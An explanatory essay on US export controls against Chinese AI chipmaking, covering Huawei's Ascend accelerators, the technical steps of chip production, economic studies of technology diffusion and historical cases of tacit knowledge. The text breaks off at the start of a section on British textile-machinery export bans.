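# Can knowledge of AI chip design be contained? Export controls, leakage and Huawei's Ascend chips

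## What it takes to make an AI chip, and what the controls cover

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use worldwide, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. In 2019 the United States government began restricting what the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei could buy from this industry, and in 2022 it extended restrictions to all of China. The Netherlands and Japan have added their own restrictions. Huawei designs its own accelerators, the Ascend line, and sells them in large numbers inside China.

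Design is only one part of what a country needs to make AI chips, so there is no single answer to whether a government can contain knowledge of it. Huawei's engineers designed the Ascend 910, an AI accelerator that the company launched in 2019 with dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) from TSMC. In 2020, a change in American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. The engineers still had their designs and experience, but they had lost access to the factory that made the chip.

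Know-how also travels in different ways. Codified knowledge can be written down and sent as a blueprint, a paper or a computer file. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and cannot be fully written down. The best-known statement of this idea is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's "we can know more than we can tell", from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Much chipmaking knowledge is in neither form, because engineers at a supplier have built it into a machine. A factory that buys the machine can use that knowledge without acquiring it.

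### The steps of making an accelerator

Chip design starts with the architecture. Engineers decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, which number formats it will use, how much memory will be close by and how chips will pass data to one another. Most of this knowledge is codified. Google's engineers described the company's first accelerator in a 2017 conference paper, universities teach the principles, and designers can take a rival's chip apart. The tacit part is judgement about trade-offs. A chip takes years to reach customers, so its architects have to guess what neural networks will look like by then, and they guess better if they have watched customers struggle with the previous generation. Engineers take that judgement with them when they change employers.

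The next step is layout. Engineers write the design in a specialised programming language, and electronic design automation (EDA) software translates it into logic gates, places billions of transistors, draws the wires between them and checks the result for errors. Three suppliers dominate: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which belongs to a German group and does much of its work in the United States. The finished layout is a file that a thief could carry off on a disk. But it fits only one factory's process, because engineers draw it using a kit of rules and models that each foundry (a company that manufactures chips others design) provides for its own transistors. A layout for TSMC's production lines is of little direct use to SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, until engineers have redone much of the work. A customer can run an old copy of the EDA software for years,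 but without the supplier it gets no support and no new versions for new processes.

Most of the difficulty lies in manufacturing. A silicon wafer spends around three months in the factory and goes through hundreds of steps, in which machines deposit thin films, print patterns on them, etch material away and implant impurities. Foundries group their processes into generations called nodes, which are named in nanometres. The names no longer correspond to any length on the chip, so transistor density is a better way to compare nodes. TSMC's N3P, a 3 nm-class process, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to the research group Epoch AI.

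Density depends above all on lithography, the printing step. The machine shines light through a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer, and focuses it on a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics gather) and k is a factor of about 0.3 at best. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm, and the best of them, with an aperture of 1.35, print lines of about 40 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and reach about 13 nm, even with a smaller aperture of 0.33. A foundry without EUV can still get finer patterns from DUV by exposing the same layer several times with different masks, but every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. Only the Dutch company ASML sells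 EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China.

Chipmakers need experience as well as machines. Settings for hundreds of steps interact, and engineers spend months finding combinations that work by running wafers, measuring and adjusting. Intel adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory reproduced an existing one down to small details, because nobody could be sure which details mattered. When TSMC set up a factory in Arizona, it flew in technicians from Taiwan to help install the equipment.

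Foundries judge their progress by yield, the share of dies that work. Stray particles and printing faults land more or less at random across the wafer, so a larger die is more likely to catch one. As Epoch AI notes, yield therefore falls exponentially with area. If there are D faults per unit of area, the share of dies of area A that escape them all is

Y = e^(−D × A)

If a factory gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone processor, that implies about 0.26 faults per square centimetre. Its yield on an 800 mm² die, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, would be 0.7 raised to the power 800/137, or about 12%. A standard 300 mm wafer fits roughly 64 such dies, of which 8 would work. With 400 mm² dies, the wafer fits about 143 and some 50 work, enough for 25 chips with two dies each and three times as much usable silicon. Huawei seems to have made a similar choice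 with its current Ascend 950, whose two dies are much smaller than its predecessor's. Epoch AI considers yield the likely reason.

The formula slightly underestimates the yield of large dies. Faults tend to cluster, which leaves more of the wafer clean, and designers include spare arithmetic units so that they can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. Nvidia's H100, the 2022 model that analysts use as a yardstick, ships with 132 of its 144 processor blocks active. Yield still falls as dies get larger, so a foundry's success with phone chips is weak evidence about its ability to make accelerators.

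The logic die then needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack memory dies and connect the stack to the logic die through thousands of tiny wires. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM, and CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. An industry body publishes the standards for HBM, but manufacturers have to learn stacking through practice. Each added layer lowers the share of stacks that work. If each layer goes on correctly 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks work and 78% of twelve-layer ones.

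In packaging, a factory mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring. A single bad joint can waste several good dies and all the memory beside them. Epoch AI points out that each failure costs more as the package gets larger, which is a problem for a company trying to make up for a weaker process node by putting more silicon into each chip.

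The last requirement is software that divides a neural network's work among the chips and keeps them busy. Nvidia's is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN. Code is codified knowledge, but this kind of software gets good through use, as AI companies push the chips to their limits and the chip designer fixes what breaks. According to Epoch AI, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Because Huawei's engineers were there, missing documentation is unlikely to have been the problem.

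### The rules since 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the American controls. A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to BIS for a licence. BIS states in advance whether it will review applications case by case or with a presumption of denial. A presumption of denial is close to a ban in practice.

| Date | What changed | What it restricts |
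|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List | American goods, software and technology going to Huawei |
| May and August 2020 | BIS extends its rules to foreign factories that use American tools or software | Manufacture of Huawei's chips abroad, above all at TSMC |
| December 2020 | BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List | American supplies for SMIC, most strictly for nodes of 10 nm and below |
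| October 2022 | BIS issues its first controls on advanced chips for all of China | Fast accelerators, tools for advanced factories, work by Americans in those factories |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands bring in their own licensing | Chipmaking tools, including ASML's better DUV machines |
| October 2023 | BIS rewrites its definition of a fast chip | Accelerators that Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 rule |
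| December 2024 | BIS controls HBM and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List | Memory for accelerators, more kinds of tools |
| April to July 2025 | Washington halts, then allows, sales of Nvidia's H20 | A slower accelerator that Nvidia made for China |
| May to July 2025 | BIS imposes, then withdraws, a licence requirement on EDA suppliers | Design software for all of China |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review | Eases a limit on finished chips |

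The 2020 change hurt Huawei most. Huawei was already on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The listing kept American companies from selling to Huawei, but TSMC is Taiwanese and kept making Huawei's chips. BIS then claimed authority over chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools or software. Every advanced foundry uses these, so TSMC stopped its shipments in September 2020. BIS has used this approach, known as the foreign direct product rule, again in later controls.

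Under BIS's 2022 rule, a finished chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for the speed of calculation and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and adopted a new measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that pack their performance into a small area. The H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores nearly 16,000. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of AI chips to China anyway. Three months later it told Nvidia that H20 shipments could resume, according to Becher's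 *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Controls on tools and parts depend on allies, since ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. The Dutch government criticised the American restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own controls on ASML's advanced machines the same year and has tightened them several times since (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Chinese firms had already stockpiled a large amount of HBM before the HBM rule of December 2024.

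American export law covers "technology" as well as goods, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An engineer who e-mails the production recipe for a controlled chip to Shanghai needs a licence, and so, as a rule, does a company that shows it to a Chinese citizen in California. The law exempts published information and the open results of basic research, which include most of what textbooks and conference papers teach about chip architecture. In October 2022 BIS also began requiring American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence to support work at Chinese factories that make advanced chips, even if the work involves no American goods. Within days of the rule's release, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

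EDA software has features of both goods and know-how, and BIS has treated it unevenly. Since 2022, BIS has had a narrow control on programs for gate-all-around transistors, the type that foundries are adopting for their newest nodes. In May 2025, during a trade dispute, it imposed a much broader control, which it dropped after about five weeks.

### The position in December 2026

The United States now permits some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation chip more powerful than any it would previously license for sale there. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and BIS began reviewing applications individually in January 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25% tariff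 on the chips as they pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

Few H200s arrived at first. In July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then much of the resistance came from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August Beijing let in the first deliveries under its own import licences. Most of each buyer's American allowance, which may be as high as 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping. Its interim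 chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. AsiaOne reports that around 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. An Internet Governance Project essay critical of the controls cites a ByteDance project in Malaysia with roughly 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has since moved to block Chinese AI companies from using data centres overseas.

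Congress is considering stricter controls. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three of them. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and would cover remote use of such chips in foreign data centres. Another, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.

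The MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking tools, would give allies with large chip industries, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to bring their controls into line with Washington's, after which the United States would impose restrictions on their toolmakers itself. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill goes "way too far" and that his government would ask Washington not to enforce it. In mid-November Reiners expected the act to end ASML's sales of new machines to China, which accounts for about a fifth of the company's revenue, and its servicing of machines already there. According to Faisal, negotiators have since softened the servicing provision so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools. The White House would in any case have discretion over enforcement. Servicing matters because chip factories rely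 on the toolmaker's own engineers for repairs and adjustment, and China cannot stockpile their experience as it can machines and spare parts.

### Three meanings of containment

People who disagree about whether the controls work often have different aims in mind. Containing a rival may mean stopping it from getting the capability at all, delaying it, or limiting how many chips it can make so that they matter less.

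American officials have mostly talked about delay. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that in advanced chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The Internet Governance Project also sees the wider debate shifting from whether controls can contain China to how long they can delay its catching up. Delay can be measured by the lag, the number of years between the leader reaching a level of performance and the follower reaching it. To compare quantity, analysts usually convert each country's output into an equivalent number of H100 chips. The two measures can give very different impressions. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, and that its output of computing power in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

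The same piece of news can therefore be strong evidence on one question and almost none on another. One working accelerator from a Chinese foundry is enough to refute the claim that controls have stopped China from making them. Using it to estimate delay requires knowing which Nvidia chip it equals, when that chip came out, and how fast Huawei would have moved if TSMC had still been available, which nobody can observe. The chip itself is little evidence of quantity, for which the useful figures are the yield on its dies and the supply of memory to go with them.

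## The argument that chip know-how will spread as computers and the internet did

Opponents of the controls often argue from the history of other technologies. The personal computer and the internet both started mainly in the United States, and within a few decades people almost everywhere were using them. On this view, AI chips will go the same way. At its strongest, the argument has five steps:

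1. Useful technologies have always spread beyond the country that first developed them, and newer ones have spread faster than older ones.
2. People, papers and products carry the knowledge. Engineers change employers and countries, researchers publish, and anyone who buys a chip can take it apart.
3. China has the engineers, the money and the home market to put this knowledge to use.
4. Export controls make learning more expensive, but no government can close all of these routes for long.
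5. So controls can only postpone the time when Chinese companies make chips as good as anyone else's.

The conclusion doesn't specify how long the delay will be. Someone who wants a ten-year lead and doesn't expect a permanent monopoly could accept all five steps and still support the controls. The argument weakens that position more if chip know-how follows the trend towards faster spreading, because the delay would then be short.

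The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented much of this argument in a May 2026 essay. The group expects China to keep reducing its dependence on American computing whatever Congress does. It argues that a limit on computing power could fail if allies disagree over who gets access, Chinese firms make their own chips, or better software does the same work with fewer chips. Citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, it also argues that a country gains more from using a technology across its economy than from developing it first. The essay is less convincing on the length of the delay. The group dismisses a lead of six or nine months as too small to decide a conflict, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's lag is several times longer.

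Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive when the essay appeared, is the best-known opponent of the export controls. According to the Internet Governance Project, he thinks they are futile because China can make up for weaker chips by combining more of them and using its other advantages. He also expects the United States to lose its dominance if its companies lose the Chinese market and the profits that pay for their research. He has called the opposing view a "loser" mentality and the comparison of chips with nuclear bombs "lousy".

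Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia earns more if Washington lets it sell to China, and the project acknowledges this. He may still be right, but his interest is a reason to judge his arguments on their merits and give his opinion no extra weight. His arguments also differ from the one set out above. Someone could believe that Chinese foundries will stay years behind and still agree with Huang that many slower chips, with enough electricity, will be good enough.

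### How economists measure the spread of a technology

Solid statistics support the claim that technologies spread, and spread faster than they used to. The best-known come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner after they were invented.

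Nobody wrote down the year in which steam shipping properly arrived in Argentina, so the two economists had to infer such dates. Their data are quantities, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of personal computers in a country each year. They treat a technology as a growing family of production methods. When a country has only a few of these methods, each new one raises productivity a lot, and later ones add less. Use of the technology therefore grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Simplified, their equation is

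ln(use) = a + g × t + k × ln(t − T) + terms for national income

where t is the current year, T is the year the technology arrived, a is a level that differs between countries, and g and k are the same for every country. The term with T in it makes the curve bend. Five years after arrival it adds k × 20% to growth each year, and fifty years after arrival it adds only k × 2%. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

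Comin and Hobijn (2008) give the procedure and detailed results in a draft of the paper, which reports a slightly higher average lag of 47 years. They first estimated g and k from American data, which they trusted most, and then found the a and T that best fitted the data for every other country. For steam and motor ships, this gave arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method gave a plausible and precise date for only 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. Most of the others implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

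*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, has since extended the work. Written for the agency's 2026 report, it covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. The table gives the average lag in years for some of the technologies in the 2008 draft and the 2026 update.

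| Technology | Year of invention | Lag, 2008 draft | Lag, 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | not covered | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | not covered | 2 |

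In the 2008 draft, a technology invented ten years later than another reached the average country 4.3 years sooner after its invention. This trend began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn point out that it can't continue forever, and a straight line through their figures would bring the lag to zero for anything invented after about 2002. Recent inventions can also spread slowly. For example, solar panels took decades to become cheap enough for most countries to consider them worth adopting.

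Comin and Hobijn attribute 54% of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and 18% to differences between countries. Anyone who uses the average lags to forecast the spread of AI chips therefore has to judge, without help from these statistics, which of the technologies the chips resemble.

The choice of technologies is another reason for caution about the idea that controls only postpone the spread of chip know-how. Fink and colleagues deliberately picked major technologies that both rich and poor economies have widely adopted. Their sample can show how long spreading takes, but not how often technologies fail to spread.

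The other reason is in the model. Comin and Hobijn assume that adopting a method costs more the closer it is to the frontier, so a country that waits pays less. In the long run the lag is then

D = c × ln(1 + b)

where b measures the barriers to adoption and c depends on how fast the frontier advances and how quickly older methods get cheaper. Each doubling of the cost of adoption, 1 + b, adds the same number of years. A very high barrier makes the lag very long, but no finite barrier stops adoption. Someone who cites the 45-year average as proof that barriers only delay is getting back an assumption that Comin and Hobijn put in at the start.

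### Arrival and intensity of use

A technology can reach a country early but still be little used there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured how intensively 25 technologies were used across 139 countries. On a graph of use against time, late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right and low intensity shifts it down, so the two can be estimated separately.

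They found that the average lag was 42 years and that other countries used technologies about 47% as intensively as Western countries, among which they include Japan. Over two centuries the gap in arrival times narrowed, but the gap in intensity widened. In their model, these two trends account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

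In these data, a technology's arrival in a country was a poor guide to how much of it the country would use, even generations later. The same may be true of Chinese chips, but for different reasons. Comin and Mestieri have in mind causes such as taxes, interest groups that block a technology and a lack of roads for cars. They weren't studying a rich industrial state that wants as many of the machines as it can get and faces a foreign embargo.

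The 2026 update partly reverses the finding on intensity. Fink and colleagues put developing economies at 53% of the advanced level on average. The gap still widens over time for technologies from before 1990 but narrows for the mobile networks that came afterwards, and developing economies are at 135% of the advanced level for 4G. The 4G figure counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone, so it measures coverage rather than use.

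### Using a technology and making it

All of these statistics are about use. Comin and Hobijn measure a country's adoption of the personal computer by the number of computers it has, and its adoption of the internet by the number of people with access, regardless of where the equipment came from. Fink and colleagues mention that Vietnam had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980. Vietnam reached that level by buying computers with foreign processors, and it still doesn't manufacture advanced processors.

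The 14-year lag for computers is therefore almost no evidence of how long it takes to learn to make a leading processor. The closer comparison is with how soon Chinese companies would use American accelerators if Washington allowed it. They would do so almost immediately, since they were buying Nvidia's current models until the 2022 rules.

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make processors on the most advanced processes, those of 3 nm or better. Their leading factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Ireland is a fourth country if one counts the slightly older process at Intel's plant there. China qualifies only if the cut-off is relaxed to include the 5 nm and 7 nm classes.

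The list used to be longer. At the start of this century, when the leading process was 130 nm, more than twenty companies had factories that could run it, including several in Japan and Europe. Most of them dropped out over the next two decades, while the use of processors spread to every country.

The main reason was money. A leading factory now costs more than $20 billion, and a company needs enormous sales to earn that back, so most chip companies chose to pay TSMC to make their chips instead. The short list is therefore weak evidence that knowledge doesn't spread, because companies that could have learned the next process decided not to. The Chinese government is willing to pay for factories that would never make commercial sense.

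A country can also lose the ability to make leading chips, as Japan did. Its companies made about half the world's chips in the late 1980s, but by the 2010s their most advanced logic factories had stopped at around 40 nm. In 2022 the government backed a new company, Rapidus, to bring leading production back. Rapidus licensed a 2 nm technology from IBM, but even with IBM's documents and Japan's strong toolmakers and chemical companies, it needed to send engineers to work beside IBM's researchers in Albany, New York.

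Taiwan and South Korea did learn to make chips. Taiwan's industry grew out of a 1976 agreement in which the American company RCA licensed a chip process and trained Taiwanese engineers in its factories. Samsung started in memory chips in 1983 with designs licensed from Micron. Comin and Hobijn found that the East Asian economies also caught up in their use of technology more generally, often adopting inventions from before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did but adopting later ones about as soon as rich countries.

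These two cases are the best historical support for the idea that chipmaking spreads. But both started with a foreign company willing to teach, and the controls are meant to prevent that kind of teaching.

Chip design has spread much further than manufacturing. Companies in the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Japan and Britain have designed AI accelerators, and most of those outside China send their layouts to TSMC or Samsung. The argument that know-how will spread as computers and the internet did is therefore reasonable for design, though the evidence for it is the number of design companies, not the adoption statistics.

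### The case that know-how stays with people

The opposing theory comes largely from the study of nuclear weapons, which many people see as the classic example of knowledge that can't be contained. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing a bomb depends on skills that designers pass on in person. If countries stopped designing weapons and the designers retired without successors, the world would lose part of the ability. A later generation could recover it only by redoing much of the original work.

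*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995) presents the evidence for general readers. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, at first expected producing plutonium and enriched uranium to be hard and turning them into a weapon to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

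The Soviet Union and Britain then tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of it from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain had a greater advantage, because several of its scientists had worked on the original, but its copy also took longer than the Manhattan Project and differed significantly from the original.

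MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who used computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that the programs didn't replace judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers.

The timing of the copies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Soviet and British engineers also had to build the industry that produced the plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists other things a country needs besides skilled designers, including processing plants, electronics specialists, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. It is hard to tell how much of a four-year delay came from missing skill and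 how much from missing factories, and the same is true of chips.

In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. This is strong evidence that intelligent outsiders can recreate a design from open sources. But the physicists never had to build the weapon, so the experiment didn't test the engineering that MacKenzie and Spinardi stress most. Both accept that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

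A later episode supports them on manufacturing. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States needed more of a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish its warheads. It had made the material itself in the 1980s, but few records of the process remained and most of the staff had left. Making it again took about ten years and more than $90 million.

Tacit knowledge can become written knowledge over time. MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*, define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This covers both skills that may be impossible to put into words and skills that nobody has yet written down. In the early twentieth century, Ford opened its factories to writers who described the assembly line in print, and other industries copied it. Some chipmaking knowledge has been recorded in a similar way. Toolmakers now sell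 machines with tested starting settings that factories once had to discover themselves.

### Battleships, stealth fighters and complexity

Gilli and Gilli (2019), two scholars of military technology, have turned the idea into a general theory of why copying has become harder. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* argues against what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantage of backwardness, the older view that a latecomer can copy what the leader has done, avoid the leader's mistakes and spend the savings on doing better.

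Andrea and Mauro Gilli say that copying a foreign weapon is worthwhile only under two conditions. The latecomer must be able to cheaply acquire the skills, laboratories and machines it needs to use foreign know-how (what economists call absorptive capacity), and the know-how must reach it before the weapon is obsolete.

The Gillis argue that complexity has undermined both conditions since the late nineteenth century. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If any two parts can interfere with each other, 500 parts create about 125,000 possible conflicts and 300,000 parts create about 45 billion. Engineers normally avoid this problem by dividing a machine into modules they can design and test separately, but the Gillis consider a modern fighter too tightly integrated for that.

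Large teams also make the knowledge harder to steal. A team of fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35, so a defector from the F-35 programme could take only a small fraction of what the team knew. The Gillis quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

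Stolen documents may also be useless without the right machines. Soviet spies obtained information on how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them.

The Gillis test the theory on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made every earlier one obsolete. Germany had only a little more than a decade of serious experience in building warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design. It still had comparable ships within three to five years. Its turbines caught up by about 1911, and Krupp's 6-inch armour was roughly as good as 8-inch British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones hit their targets.

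China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with advantages Germany had lacked. Its economy grew by about 3,000% between 1991 and 2017, compared with 88% for Germany between 1890 and 1916. Foreign aerospace companies had set up in China, Russia had licensed a fighter to it, and hackers had taken about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft. China also had the wreck of an F-117 from Serbia.

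In 2017 China commissioned the J-20. The Gillis judged it inferior to the American F-22, which had entered service twelve years earlier, because it was easier to detect from the sides and rear and its engines were too weak. China had spent about $22 billion on developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Copying also saved little money. The Gillis put the saving at 14 to 20% per aircraft, though the prices they cite ($100 to 120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22) imply 16 to 30%. When the US Air Force studied restarting F-22 production six years after it had stopped, it expected to spend $10 billion.

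The political scientist Robert Farley questioned the comparison in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). He pointed out that Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, and that Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain built one. Stealth required new research. Precision-guided weapons might be a fairer modern equivalent, since they also combine existing technologies, and China has done better with them. If Farley is right, the Gillis have mainly shown that combinations of known parts are easier to copy than new science, which could have been just as true in 1906. He also noted that they leave out legal barriers such as export controls.

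The Gillis replied in the same magazine, The Diplomat, with *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). They argued that every subsystem of a fighter must be nearly perfect. Even a 0.1% chance of engine failure, for example, is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. They wrote that China's weakness extended beyond stealth to engines and aerospace software, and had also affected its older types of fighter. This is a good answer to the claim that stealth was China's only problem, but a weaker one to Farley's point that the two cases differ in kind.

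The political scientist Michael Horowitz was one of the writers the Gillis set out to refute. He had written that specific military technologies aren't difficult to copy, and had warned that closer links with commercial industry could make them more "lootable". Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in *International Security* in autumn 2019, and the Gillis' rejoinder appeared with their response under the title *Correspondence*. Horowitz's point about commercial links matters most for chips, because phone and computer makers pay for most of the industry's progress.

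The two countries also started from different positions. The Gillis describe both Germany and China as weak in the relevant industry at the outset, but Germany in 1906 was among the leading industrial economies, and by their own account it caught up by drawing on Krupp's steel and the world's best chemical companies. China in the 1990s was a poor country whose aircraft factories had experience mainly with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China may have taken longer because the technology was more complex or because it started further behind, and two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations.

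Events since 2019 have been mixed for the theory. China has now built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, and it fits them with Chinese engines, but this took more than two decades and a great deal of money. The Gillis claimed only that China couldn't catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and the record still favours that claim.

### What each side should expect from chips

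If chip know-how spreads as computers did, Chinese companies' lag behind the leaders should shrink with each generation. The controls would set these companies back at first but matter less every year, as engineers found other suppliers and methods. More countries should also become leading manufacturers.

If the Gillis are right, the lag in manufacturing should hold steady or grow, because each new process adds steps that interact with the old ones. Chinese companies should be close to the leaders in design and much further behind in production. They should also spend about as much as the leaders did to reach the same point, and still need trial and error even when they have the documents.

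Chips differ from fighter jets in ways that help a follower catch up. An accelerator has billions of transistors, but designers repeat a small number of blocks many times, so it is far less complex than one would expect from the transistor count. Commercial experience also transfers more easily to AI chips than it does to weapons in the Gillis' account. A foundry that makes phone processors learns on the same machines it will use for accelerators, much as car companies moved into aircraft engines during the First World War.

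Chip makers also get practice faster than aircraft makers. An aircraft company may finish a few dozen fighters in a year, while a chip factory processes thousands of wafers a month, measures them and adjusts its process. Even if none of the leader's tacit knowledge leaks, a factory with enough wafers and customers can develop its own.

The leader's advantage lies in the machines and in the pace of change. Chinese foundries have no EUV machines to practise on, and the few companies that make the most advanced tools learn from every customer. By the time a follower has mastered one process, TSMC may be one or two processes ahead. A fighter jet can stay useful for thirty years, but buyers start to lose interest in an accelerator after three or four, which leaves less time to profit from copying it.

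The two theories also lead to different advice on what to control. If knowledge escapes through people, papers and products, there is little point in guarding just one of them. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right that the most valuable skills aren't in papers, publication is a smaller risk than whole teams changing employers or a toolmaker's engineers working inside a Chinese factory.

Leaks therefore make a good test. If documents contain most of what a factory needs, one that obtains a rival's process files should improve sharply within a year or two. If skill and machines matter more, the files should help only a factory that already has suitable equipment and people who have run a similar process.

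## Two controls that were abandoned: British textile machinery and American encryption software

For more than a century, Britain tried to stop its textile machines, and the workers who could build them, from leaving the country. In the 1990s the United States tried something similar with encryption software. Both governments gave up, and opponents of technology controls often cite one case or the other. But the cases had little in common. Knowledge of a spinning machine was partly in the hardware and partly in mechanics' heads, whereas an encryption program is text that anyone with a suitable computer can run.

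### What Britain banned

Parliament banned the export of the stocking frame, a knitting machine, in 1696. In 1719 Parliament also made it a crime to recruit skilled British workers in wool, metal and certain other trades for a foreign country. Artisans were still leaving a century later, so in December 1814 the government reprinted the penalties in The Gazette, its official newspaper. A recruiter's first offence carried a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. A worker abroad who ignored an official warning to come home within six months lost his property in Britain, his right to inherit and the protection of the Crown.

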